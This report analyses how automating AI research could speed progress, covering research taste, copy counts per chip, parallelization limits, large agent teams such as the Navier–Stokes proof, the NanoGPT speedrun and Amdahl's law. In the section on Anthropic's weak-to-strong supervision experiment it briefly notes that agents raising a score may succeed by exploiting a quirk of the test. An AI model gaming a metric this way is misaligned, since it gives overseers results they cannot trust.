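Thomas Kwa deliberately left superhuman research taste out of his forecast in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), published by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems. His model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Kwa treats early research taste as an extension of the planning that coding already involves. His model still predicts that AI will take over more than 99% of AI research, so near-complete automation doesn't depend on the disputed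 extrapolation. But Kwa grants that takeoff could be faster than his model predicts if superhuman taste made AI development orders of magnitude more efficient.

The AI Futures Project is particularly interested in whether taste could make progress accelerate by itself, with no further gains in coding and no extra chips. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) calls this a taste-only singularity. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable, which improves the software, and the improved software yields AI systems with better taste. Working against this, each improvement is harder to find than the last. How much harder depends on the returns to software research, r. If r is 1, every doubling of software efficiency takes twice as much research as the one before. Taste then has to double each time efficiency doubles, or progress slows down. More generally, progress accelerates if

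m × r > 1

where m is the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of software efficiency.

With Lifland's median settings, taste falls short of this threshold, and each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the last. The shortfall is small, since the model's equations imply that taste would reach the threshold if m were about a quarter higher. Because the inputs are so uncertain, doublings get faster in 38% of the model's simulations.

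The project had no direct measurements of m, so it combined survey answers about the gap between median and top researchers with data on how quickly AI systems had passed through the human range at other tasks. In the AXRP interview, published in August 2026, Lifland said that essentially nobody had publicly studied how fast AI taste improves as models become more generally capable. Jaffe and Sherburn published such a measurement two months later. Putting their estimate into the AI Futures Model raised the chance of acceleration from taste alone to 88%, up from 51% in the version they used.

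They describe this as a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. It assumes that taste improves as quickly in a leading company's research as it did on eight problems that each needed a single chip. It also assumes that strategic taste, which they didn't measure, keeps up. The models had made their gains mostly by tuning and combining known methods, and progress could slow if further gains require new ones. But AI companies may not yet be training models specifically for research taste, and could speed up the trend if they did. The measurement justifies taking acceleration from taste more seriously than the original 38% suggested, but 88% is too high for a trend less than a year old.

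### Copies with the same blind spots

If a company fills every post with copies of one model, the copies will all make the same mistakes. Suppose 100 good ideas are within reach and the model fails to recognize 30 of them as good. A thousand copies will miss the same 30. Adding a second, equally good model whose errors are unrelated to the first's would reduce the number missed to about 9.

Human researchers get some of this benefit by disagreeing. Baig and colleagues analyzed the arguments between their safety researchers and traced 23% of the disagreements to different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would work in new settings. Researchers with different expectations back different projects, and some of them turn out to be right. Copies of one model with the same information would tend to back the same project. They would also share bad habits, so if Fable 5.1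 filled every research post at a company, teams throughout it would be prone to mistake lucky results for real ones.

The usual reply is that copies don't have to be identical in practice, because a company can give them different things to read. Baig and colleagues got varied proposals from Opus 4.6 this way. For each research question, they ran the model 20 times, varying the paper summaries it saw, and collected four proposals from each run. *IdeaTaste* likewise found that proposals from AI models, taken together, can cite as wide a range of earlier work as a human research community does. Such variety is easy to produce, but its value is less certain, because experts thought the AI ideas furthest from anything humans had pursued were the least likely to succeed.

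Someone also has to choose among the varied proposals. If the same model chooses, it can discard the ideas that the variety was meant to supply. A company could guard against this by having differently trained models choose, or by giving some of its chips to projects that its main model rates poorly. The second option leaves fewer chips for the projects the main model rates highly. The first helps only if the other models' judgment is nearly as good as the main model's and their errors are different. Their errors may be similar, because developers train their models on much of the same text.

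Shared faults are at least easier to correct than the varied faults of a human staff, because a company can correct them in every copy at once. If it finds that its AI researchers don't repeat their experiments, it can change their instructions or training, and every copy will start repeating them. A research director would have to persuade each of several hundred people to do the same. But somebody has to notice the fault first, so it would make sense to have human researchers or a different model check a sample of the copies' decisions.

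## Running many AI researchers at once

Once an AI system can do a researcher's job, the size of a company's research staff depends mainly on how many chips it has. A leading AI company employs at most a few thousand researchers, and hiring more is slow and expensive. But the company could run millions of copies of an AI system on hardware it already has. The speed-up in research would depend on how much of the work the copies can usefully do in parallel.

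### How many copies a company could run

One can estimate the number of copies by dividing the computing power a company sets aside for AI researchers by the computing power one copy needs. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, start from the chips used for training. Training a leading model takes far more computing power than running a copy of it, so a company that has finished training can use the same chips to run many copies. In March 2025 they estimated that it could probably run hundreds of thousands, each producing about ten words per second.

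A rule of thumb shows why the number is so large. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per model parameter for each token of data (a token is a word or part of a word), while generating a token takes about two. The size of the model cancels out, leaving

copies = 3 × training tokens / (training time in seconds × tokens per second per copy)

If a company trains a model on 15 trillion tokens over 90 days, and each copy writes 13 tokens (about ten words) per second, the same chips can run about 450,000 copies. The real number would be somewhat lower, because chips usually run less efficiently when generating text than when training.

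Eth and Davidson expected the number of AI researchers running at once to reach many millions within a few years. A developer with 100 times the training compute does best by making the model about ten times as large and training it on ten times as much data. Each copy then needs ten times as much computing power to run, but the developer has 100 times as much, so it can run ten times as many copies.

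These figures are based on the assumptions that the company uses all its training chips to run researchers, leaving none for training the next model, and that any efficiency gains go into running more copies, not faster ones. The most doubtful assumption is that each copy does as much as a top human researcher. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that the first systems able to automate AI research might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand experts, no more than the leading companies already have. But this limit would not last long if efficiency kept doubling every six months, as they estimate.

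Other estimates allow for thinking time by counting tokens. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 processed about 19 trillion tokens a day. People think at around 380 words per minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which would make GPT-5 equivalent to 80 million workers. But GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for software tasks that take a person an hour, which implies only 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Epoch AI's combined estimate was 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. This estimate applied only to tasks GPT-5 could already do.

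In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use the same method for AI research. They estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens a day, and that a researcher's working day corresponds to about 5 × 10^5 tokens, the average that models produced in benchmark runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first by the second gives 20 million researchers, with an uncertainty of about a factor of ten in either direction. The benchmark figure counts the tokens models used, whether or not they did as much as a person would in a day. The calculation also assumes that expert-level systems will cost no more to run than today's.

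The 20 million figure assumes the use of all OpenAI's capacity for running models, including what now serves its customers. If a company with 2,000 human researchers devoted a tenth of that capacity to research, it would have 2 million AI researchers, or a thousand for each human one.

The supply of chips is also growing quickly. According to Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, computing power grew 2.6 times in that year, and the capacity to run AI agents grew almost twice as much. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the hardware produced over the next two years could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's most capable models. Those chips will be spread across the industry, and most will do other work. But a leading company's share could support far more AI researchers than the company has human ones,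 unless each AI researcher needs an enormous amount of computation.

### What the extra researchers add

A thousand times the researchers will not do a thousand times the useful work. Forecasters usually describe the loss with the parallelization exponent, λ:

useful effort = researchers^λ

where both quantities are multiples of their present values. At λ = 0.4, 50 times the researchers give 50^0.4, or about 5 times the effort. At λ = 0.5 they give about 7 times.

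| λ | 10 times the researchers | 50 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 4.8 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 7.1 | 32 |
| 0.75 | 5.6 | 19 | 178 |
| 1 (no loss) | 10 | 50 | 1,000 |

The last researchers to join add much less than these averages. At λ = 0.5, one more researcher on a team that has already grown fiftyfold adds only 7% of what the average member of the original team contributed. Even so, copies are cheap enough that a company might add many more.

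Progress depends on computing power for experiments as well as useful effort. In the simplest production function, with an exponent of 0.5 on labor and experiment compute held fixed, 32 times the effort makes progress 5.6 times as fast.

Part of the loss comes from duplication. Suppose there are 100 promising ideas and each researcher picks one at random. Ten researchers will cover about 9.6 different ideas, 100 will cover 63, and 500 will cover 99. Going from 10 to 100 researchers multiplies the number of ideas covered by 6.6 (λ = 0.82), but going from 100 to 500 multiplies it by only 1.6 (λ = 0.28). Even if a manager assigned each idea to a different researcher, 400 of the 500 would have nothing new to try.

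Dividing up the work takes coordination. Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of an operating system at IBM, argued in 1975 that adding people to a late software project makes it later. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) describes Brooks's law as communication overhead growing with the square of team size. Ten people form 45 pairs, and 10,000 form about 50 million. If everyone spends 1% of the day keeping up with each colleague, a team of 51 spends half its time communicating and does the work of about 25 people, while a team of 101 spends all its time communicating.

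Large organizations avoid this by splitting into groups that exchange only summaries, though some groups then repeat each other's work. Brooks's law suggests that the formula is, if anything, too optimistic for badly organized teams, because the formula implies that adding people always helps when λ is above zero. The law doesn't provide a value for λ.

Some steps also have to wait for others. If a project needs ten week-long experiments, each depending on the result of the last, it will take at least ten weeks however many researchers work on it. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more. Additional researchers can pursue other projects in the meantime, but those may be less promising.

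### Why estimates of λ differ

Economists usually estimate λ by fitting a model to the history of technology. When growth is steady, the model implies

growth rate of technology = (λ / β) × growth rate of researchers

where β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4 for technology in general. If the number of researchers grows by 4% a year, technology then grows by 0.75 / 2.4 × 4%, or 1.25% a year, the rate that the paper assumes for the economy as a whole.

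But λ = 0.375 and β = 1.2 would produce the same growth. So we can infer the ratio of λ to β from steady past growth, but not λ itself. The ratio matters for whether progress keeps accelerating, but the immediate gain from a sudden increase in researchers depends only on λ. With 50 times the researchers, the first pair of values gives 19 times the effort and the second gives 4.3 times.

Estimates from AI research itself are even higher. Chan and colleagues average Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's results for three subfields of AI and get λ = 1.40. At that value, 50 times the researchers would do about 240 times the work. Researchers can make each other more productive, for example by specializing, but this seems very unlikely to outweigh duplication in a workforce of millions. Computing power grew quickly over the period studied, so the estimate may attribute to researchers some progress that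 came from having more chips. Ho and Whitfill also had to approximate the number of researchers by counting people who published papers in each subfield, which missed people in neighboring fields whose work contributed.

Any value from the past might also not hold for a very large workforce. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that a growing population of AI researchers could do the most easily divided work first, making each additional researcher harder to use. Chan and colleagues likewise warn that economists have tested these models against growth of only a few percent a year.

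### A ceiling on parallel work

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Phil Trammell (2026) argues that research can absorb only so many researchers at once. In his example, no number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double a robot factory's productivity in the next ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. A constant λ, by contrast, implies that a large enough team could finish any project in any amount of time. At λ = 0.5, for instance, about 2.8 billion times the present staff would do a year's work in ten minutes.

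The ceiling depends on what Trammell calls parallelization technology, the tools and methods that let researchers divide up work, do the parts at the same time and combine the results. An accurate simulator of the factory, for example, would let engineers test many changes at once. In AI research, Trammell cites Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of agents. The amount of research effort that a project can use is then the smaller of two quantities:

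usable effort = min(research effort available, effort that current tools can absorb)

If current tools allowed at most 100,000 researchers to work productively, a company with 2 million copies of an AI researcher would gain nothing from the other 1.9 million until it had better tools, though it could use their chips for something else, such as experiments. Developing better tools is also a research problem, so there is a limit to how many researchers can usefully work on that too.

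What happens after AI has automated research depends on how quickly the ceiling rises. Suppose that each doubling in the quality of algorithms lets the company run twice as many researchers, but makes the next doubling take 1.5 times as much work. Ignore any other losses from working in parallel. Trammell's three cases then look like this:

- The ceiling rises at least as fast as the number of researchers. Usable effort doubles each time, so the pace of progress rises by a third (2 / 1.5) with every doubling in quality. After five doublings it is 4.2 times as fast. This is the result of the standard models, which have no ceiling.
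- The ceiling rises more slowly than the number of researchers, but fast enough to outrun the growing difficulty of the work. If it rises 1.7 times with each doubling in quality, progress still accelerates, but after five doublings it is only 1.9 times as fast.
- The ceiling rises just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty, or 1.5 times per doubling. Progress continues at a constant rate. It may be much faster than before automation, but it doesn't keep accelerating.

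Trammell doesn't claim to know which case applies to AI research. He thinks that in the past, a shortage of researchers usually held technology back more than a shortage of ways to use them. That gives some support to expecting a fast takeoff, but the number of researchers in that period was growing by a few percent a year. Parallelization technology could easily have kept up with that growth and could still fall far behind when a company adds a million researchers at once.

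He does expect AI teams to be much easier to coordinate than human ones. New copies can start with the same knowledge and project information, so they don't need years of education or weeks of settling in. They can share code and experiment logs directly. Eth and Davidson add that an AI system could work out a research plan and then copy itself, so the whole team would understand the plan from the start. AI researchers also presumably won't leave to found a competitor. Copies of one model now tend to think alike, but Trammell expects that developers could eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones.

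For these reasons, Trammell thinks the switch from human to AI researchers could raise the ceiling greatly, but only once. The advantages mostly help with coordination. Shared logs should also reduce duplication, since each copy can check what the others have tried. But even a company with no coordination problems would still have to wait for training runs and other experiments to finish.

### What large teams of agents have done

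To measure how much adding AI researchers helps, an experiment has to give teams of different sizes the same problem and the same amount of time, and use the same AI model in every team. None of the best-known cases was set up this way.

The largest is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. In September 2026 its agents proved that these equations can produce infinite speeds in a finite time, even when the fluid starts smoothly and only a smooth force acts on it. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once, and found it 88 hours after the first agents started. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

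To keep the agents from duplicating each other's work, OpenAI divided them into groups and let them communicate only within their own group. It gave the groups different versions of the problem, some to prove and some to disprove, and encouraged the agents to try a variety of approaches. Later, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on to others, including the group that succeeded.

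The 10,000 agents sent 2.7 million messages while solving the problem, about 270 per agent, or three an hour. There were far fewer messages than the 50 million possible pairs of agents. Brooks's law evidently doesn't prevent a team of this size from working, provided that most of its members don't have to talk to each other.

The agents also produced about 130 billion tokens, or 13 million each. Each agent averaged about 1.2 million tokens every eight hours, more than twice the figure Chan and colleagues use for a researcher's working day but within their range of uncertainty. If OpenAI can generate 10^13 tokens a day, it could have run about 280 teams of this size at once, although the new model may have cost more per token than the ones it offers customers.

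This case shows that a very large team can solve a very hard problem, but not that the team needed to be so large. Nobody reported what 1,000 agents would have achieved in the same 88 hours. The closest comparison is that nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to solve a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. But OpenAI had included that problem as an easier one, and the Navier–Stokes agents then started from its solution. OpenAI also switched the Navier–Stokes agents to a better-trained version of the model partway through. Some of the success therefore came from solving the easier problem first and from better individual agents.

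Mathematics is also unusually well suited to large teams. A team needs only one correct proof, however many of its members fail, and a computer can check the result. In this case, formalizing and checking the proof took another 17 hours. In AI research, agents often can't tell whether an idea works without running an experiment, so a hundred times as many agents may need a hundred times as many chips.

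Anthropic compared a team of Claude agents with human researchers on an AI research problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the stronger model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as it would have after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in roughly a week. The agents worked in parallel and shared their findings, and they reached 97% after a total of 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing power.

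These figures don't give a reliable estimate of λ, because the agents differed from the people in skill and speed as well as in number, and the score could not go above 100%. Ignoring those problems, λ would be about 0.6, since the agents put in ten times the hours (if the two people worked 40 hours each) and got about four times the result. To measure the effect of team size, Anthropic would have had to run smaller teams of the same agents.

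The agents' method also didn't carry over cleanly to the much larger models that Anthropic uses in its products. Methods that work on small models often fail on large ones, whether people or agents find them. Large teams have an additional problem, because when many agents try to raise the same score, some will succeed by luck or by exploiting a quirk of the test. If 1,000 agents each test a worthless change, the best result will on average be more than three standard deviations above the true value, compared with about one and a half with ten agents. Larger teams therefore have to put more effort into repeating their best results, preferably at a larger scale. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

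### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as quickly as possible on eight chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a speed-up of about 31 times. The code for every record is public, so anyone can see what kind of idea each improvement needed.

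Most of the progress came from fairly simple ideas. Adjusting settings, adopting new software libraries and adapting known techniques together made training about 21 times as fast. One record, for example, gained 30% mainly by switching to a newly released library. There were fewer deeper ideas, but one, a training method called Muon, has since been used to train much larger models. As contributors used up the techniques they could borrow, they had to invent more of their own. Only one of the first 20 records relied on a new idea, compared with a third of the later ones.

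Four of the records credit an AI agent alongside a human contributor. All four were useful, and one agent found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months. None introduced a deep new idea, but four recent human records chosen at random might not have either. The records don't show how much guidance the agents received, how much computing power they used or how often they failed.

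Prime Intellect, an AI company, let agents work on the speedrun autonomously and published about 10,000 logs of their runs. The agents were very good at searching through settings and combining existing methods, but they struggled to come up with new ideas and needed new human records to keep improving. Agents using Codex could spend hours adjusting the same few settings. A larger team of agents would search through settings sooner because the work is easy to divide, but adding still more agents would help little if they all then ran out of ideas at the same point.

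None of this measures how progress depends on the number of researchers, since people and agents joined the contest at different times and built on each other's records. But the speedrun would be a good place to measure it. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents a problem like this one for a fixed period, to find the point where additional agents mostly duplicate work or get in each other's way. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how many more agents those tools allow to work together usefully. The period has to be fixed because improvements get harder to find as a project goes on, and that slowdown could otherwise be mistaken for a poor return on adding agents.

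An easier test is to check whether each of the 77 improvements in the existing records works without the ones before it. If most do, separate teams could have found them at the same time. If many work only in combination with earlier improvements, contributors probably had to find them in sequence, and a larger team would have saved less time. Either test would probably make large teams look more useful than they would be at an AI company, because a speedrun experiment takes only a minute or two, while a full training run can take months.

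## Running AI researchers faster than people

When each discovery depends on the last, speeding up researchers saves far more time than adding more of them. Serial speed is how fast one researcher gets through steps that must be done in order, such as interpreting a result, planning the next test and writing its code. Suppose a project has 20 such steps that each take a person a week. Ten researchers at normal speed might still need most of the 20 weeks, but one who works ten times as fast would finish in two.

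Making researchers faster also avoids the extra briefing and duplicated work that come with adding more of them. Forecasters therefore apply the parallelization exponent to the number of researchers but not to their speed. At an exponent of 0.4, having 50 times as many researchers is worth about as much as having the same researchers work five times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that if every researcher at a company worked 30 times as fast, its algorithms would improve 7 times as fast on the same chips. Having 30 times as many researchers as well would multiply that pace by only another 3, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.

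Running AI researchers faster doesn't make them better at research. One that lacks the judgment to see why an experiment failed may still not see it after thinking for 50 times as long.

### Where a figure of 50 times comes from

To meet Kokotajlo and Lifland's milestone of a superhuman AI researcher, a system must finish tasks 30 times as fast as the best human. A forecast quoted in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* predicts 10 to 100 times human speed, with the caveat that slow software or the physical world may hold the system back. Greenblatt and Lifland (2025) use a figure of 50 times human speed in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*.

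The figure includes a factor of 3 for working around the clock, which leaves a factor of about 17 for getting more done per hour. Most of that comes from generating text faster than a human can think, and some comes from handing easy steps to weaker models. An AI researcher can share everything it knows about the task with such a model, whereas a human researcher would have to brief an assistant.

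Text generation is already fast enough for AI researchers to run at 50 times human speed. Epoch AI estimates that people think at 380 words per minute, or about 8 tokens per second, so 50 times that speed is about 400 tokens per second. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced in August that GPT-5.6 Sol could generate up to 750 tokens per second, or 14 times its standard speed. That service runs on specialized Cerebras chips, but high speeds don't require them. *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026) reports that a later and larger model runs up to 8 times as fast as its standard mode on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which AI companies use widely.

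But an AI system may need many more tokens than a person to do the same task. GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. At 750 tokens per second, that takes between 2 and 22 minutes, so the model would be 2.7 to 27 times as fast as the person. If it also worked around the clock, the range would rise to roughly 8 to 80 times. A 50-fold speed-up is therefore plausible for tasks that AI systems can do with few tokens, but not yet for tasks that take them many.

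These figures also leave out any time the model spends waiting for other software. Even without such waits, faster generation may not shorten a job in proportion. Cerebras' *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* reports that the fast version of GPT-5.6 Sol generates text 11 times as fast as Claude Fable 5. In Cerebras' own test on 2,500 difficult exam questions, the fast version of Sol took 11 hours and 11 minutes, while Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes, only 7 times as long. The two models may have written different amounts per question.

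### Trading copies for speed

A company can run its AI researchers faster by running fewer of them on the same chips. To produce each token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. It can use one reading to produce a token for each of many copies of the model, but it must also read a separate record of what each copy has written so far. Each round of reading therefore takes longer when more copies share the chip.

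AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario by the AI Futures Project, gives an example with 1,000 powerful chips of a kind it expects in 2027. The model's parameters take up 5 terabytes, and the records for 440 copies take up another 11. A chip that reads 720 terabytes per second can read all 16 terabytes 45 times a second, generating one token for each copy each time, so the 1,000 chips can run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second each. To run copies faster, the company can spread the model over ten chips and let only ten copies share them. The ten chips then read only 5.3 terabytes per round, at ten times the speed of one chip, so the 1,000 chips can run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second each.

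The forecast is that a company will choose an option in between, equivalent to about 75,000 copies at 230 tokens per second on 1,000 chips. The last two columns of the table show estimates of the useful effort from each option, calculated as speed times the number of copies raised to the power λ, the parallelization exponent.

| Copies | Tokens per second, each | Tokens per second, all copies | Useful effort if λ = 0.5 | Useful effort if λ = 0.75 |
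|---|---|---|---|---|
| 440,000 | 45 | 20 million | 1 | 1 |
| 75,000 | 230 | 17 million | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 1,350 | 1.4 million | 1.4 | 0.3 |

Running the copies five times as fast reduces total output by only about an eighth, which is worth it at either value of λ. Increasing from there to the highest speed cuts the remaining output by more than 90% and leaves the company worse off. So the best choice is probably many fairly fast copies. A company could still run a few at the highest speed for work that everyone else is waiting for.

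Prices give a rough check on these figures. In February 2026, the programmer Simon Willison reported in *Claude* (2026) that Anthropic was offering Claude Opus 4.6 at 2.5 times its usual speed for six times the price. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists the Ultrafast mode of its GPT-6.2 models at three times the standard rate until the end of February 2027 and six times after that. If that mode is 8 times as fast, as it was for GPT-6 Astra, then at the later price a fixed budget pays for one forty-eighth as many copies. At λ = 0.5, those copies would do about 15% more useful work than the larger number of standard-speed copies. Prices include profit margins and discounts, so a company running its own models could face a better trade-off.

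### A company with one week and a company with 50 years

Nobody has seen what a company could do with researchers who work 50 times as fast, so Greenblatt and Lifland instead ask how much a company would lose if its researchers were 50 times slower. They imagine three companies with the same total computing power, measured in years of use of an Nvidia H100 chip.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
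|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality | Median at a leading AI company | Typical mix after rapid hiring | As good as the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing power (H100-years) | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company of the near future. AutomatedCorp represents the same company after AI has taken over its research. Its researchers work 50 times as fast, so they experience one calendar year as 50 years. To them, the company's 10 million chips seem 50 times slower, so the table lists 200,000 for AutomatedCorp.

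Greenblatt, who wrote most of the piece, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves. If so, going from SlowCorp's staff to NormalCorp's speeds up progress at least tenfold. Going from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp brings the same 50-fold increase in time, along with better researchers and a larger increase in their number, so it should also speed up progress at least tenfold. Greenblatt's best guess is about 20 times. People who expect faster researchers to make little difference would have to either explain why slower ones would do so much harm or believe that SlowCorp would do nearly as well as NormalCorp.

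Staff grows 5-fold in the first step and 50-fold in the second because extra researchers add less when there are already many. With a parallelization exponent of 0.7 for the first increase and 0.3 for the second, each increase multiplies useful effort by about 3.

The two steps could still differ in other ways. Greenblatt accepts that a week may be too short for people to get started on anything, so SlowCorp might do worse than you would expect from its lack of time alone. SlowCorp also loses its best researchers, while AutomatedCorp mainly improves the rest. If a few people make most of the important decisions, losing them slows progress more than improving everyone else speeds it up.

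The most damaging objection came from a reader commenting on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*. AI companies have adapted their methods to their current numbers of researchers and chips. SlowCorp suddenly has 625,000 chips per researcher, and it can't finish a normal training run, because that takes more than a week. A company that had always worked this way would have designed training runs that finish in a day and automated much of the planning of experiments. It would still be slower than NormalCorp, but nobody knows by how much. So part of the tenfold gap comes from SlowCorp's lack of time to adapt, and that part isn't evidence of what AutomatedCorp would gain.

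AutomatedCorp would also need to adapt to having so few chips per researcher, but the same commenter thought its staff would have plenty of time to do so. The objection therefore weakens the argument for a tenfold gain, but it doesn't show that the gain would be small.

In reply to a related objection, Greenblatt argued that AI research has already coped with a huge change in its inputs. The computing power used in research grew more than ten-million-fold between 2012 and 2025, and the field kept making progress. But researchers had 13 years to adapt to this growth. Another commenter pointed out that the largest training runs grew too, so the number of experiments near the largest scale may not have risen much. If researchers learn the most from those experiments, the period doesn't show what happens when labor becomes abundant but such experiments remain scarce.

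Many ideas that help small models fail in large ones. Greenblatt suggested that AutomatedCorp could aim for a smaller final model. If it cut its largest training run by a factor of about 1,000, it would have enough compute for many experiments close to that size. This would set the company back by a little over four years of algorithmic progress at the current pace, which it could soon make up if it were progressing 20 times as fast. The commenter found this plausible but doubted that it would always work. Researchers could hardly have developed today's reasoning models by experimenting on models the size of GPT-2, which weren't capable enough to show whether the methods worked.

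Greenblatt argues more broadly that there is nothing special about human speed. Aliens who thought 50 times more slowly than we do, but had as many chips, might suspect that faster researchers would help very little, and by Greenblatt's estimate they would be wrong. Without specific evidence that research is close to a limit at our speed, we have no more reason than they do to expect small gains. This is a reasonable starting point, but measurements of how long experiments take and how often researchers are waiting for them might provide such evidence.

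Kokotajlo and Lifland reach a similar figure by a different method. A researcher who works 30 times as fast has a thirtieth as much computing power per hour of thought. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked six AI safety researchers how fast their work would go with a tenth of the computing power, and the median answer was 60% of the current pace. Researchers at leading companies depend more on chips, so they lowered this to 40%, then extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth of the computing power. Thirty times the speed at 22% of the efficiency gives the factor of 7 mentioned earlier. The same relationship gives about 9 for researchers who are 50 times as fast, before counting any gain from having more or better researchers. But both methods rest on guesses about situations nobody has experienced, and Lifland worked on both.

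Greenblatt thinks that if AutomatedCorp did progress more than 20 times as fast, it would be hard to avoid at least three years of overall AI progress within one year. That would meet most definitions of a fast takeoff.

### When researchers have to wait

If researchers' own work takes up a share p of a project's elapsed time, and they become s times as fast, Amdahl's law gives

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

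For p = 0.3 and s = 50, the speed-up is 1 / (0.7 + 0.006), or 1.4. For p = 0.9, it is 1 / (0.1 + 0.018), or 8.5.

| Share of elapsed time spent on researchers' work | Researchers 8 times as fast | 50 times as fast | Unlimited speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 99% | 7.5 | 34 | 100 |

If researchers' work takes up less than half of a project's time, running them 50 times as fast speeds up the project little more than running them 8 times as fast. For a 50-fold speed-up alone to make the project go 10 times as fast, their work would have to take up at least 92% of the time.

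*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* used this reasoning against Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast, in which AI systems speed up research by 5 times, then 25, and eventually 2,000. The objection depended on the assumption that some of the work of building better models would fall outside an AI researcher's job, so people would still do it at human speed. *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* partly withdrew the objection because the forecast's milestones turned out to cover all of that work, which leaves no slow human tasks once AI systems reach them. But the milestones don't make experiments run any faster, so Amdahl's law still applies to the time spent waiting for results.

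Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that the law limits how quickly a company can repeat its current process, but not how much it learns each time. This is correct, but it is an argument for better judgment, so speed helps only if researchers use the extra time to make better choices. A researcher who is 50 times as fast has the equivalent of 50 weeks to think during a week-long experiment, and the fiftieth week is probably worth much less than the first. A commenter on Greenblatt and Lifland's piece suspected that the value of such extra thinking declines quickly.

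Faster researchers can also shorten the wait for experiments, by letting the company give all its chips to one team at a time. Suppose five teams each have a fifth of the chips, and each team's project takes ten days of work and ten days of running experiments. If one team got all the chips and its experiments ran five times as fast, it would finish in 12 days instead of 20. The gain is small because the chips would sit idle while the team worked. But if the team also worked 50 times as fast, its part would take under five hours, and the whole project would take 2.2 days.

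This way, the company would get the most important results first and could use them to plan later experiments. It wouldn't run more experiments overall, since the other four teams would have to wait their turn. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that even a system that only sped up coding would make research 1.5 to 3 times as fast through this kind of prioritization. The gain is smaller for experiments that can't run much faster on more chips.

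### What decides the share of time spent waiting

In early 2024 Lifland wrote a simulation that represents individual experiments. *Pseudocode for the model* describes a pool of 10,000 possible experiments, each with its own times for design, programming, running and analysis, and its own effect on algorithmic efficiency. The elapsed time for one experiment is

design + programming + (running time × monitoring factor) + analysis

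A team has to design, program, run and analyze an experiment in sequence. As AI improves, it speeds up every step except the run itself. The monitoring factor starts at 1 and falls as researchers get better at stopping experiments once their results are clear. Kokotajlo and Lifland note that even medium-sized experiments often run overnight with nobody watching.

Suppose that an experiment takes three weeks to prepare, two weeks to run and one week to analyze. The researchers' work takes four of the six weeks, or 67%. If they work 50 times as fast, their part takes about half a day and the whole experiment takes 2.1 weeks, making it 2.9 times as fast. If they also stop experiments halfway through on average, the total falls to 1.1 weeks, making the process 5.6 times as fast as it was originally.

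However, teams in the simulation don't have to sit idle during a run, because they can run up to three experiments at once. At human speed, the team in this example is always busy and completes an experiment every four weeks. At 50 times the speed, it keeps three experiments running almost all the time and completes one about every five days. It therefore completes nearly six times as many experiments, even though each one is only 2.9 times as fast.

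So the number of completed experiments can rise by more than Amdahl's law suggests for a single project. But the extra experiments need chips, since the team in this example goes from having half an experiment running on average to having almost three. The simulation doesn't make experiments compete for a fixed supply of chips, and uses a limit of three experiments per team as a substitute. A company whose chips were already fully in use couldn't get this gain unless it made its experiments smaller.

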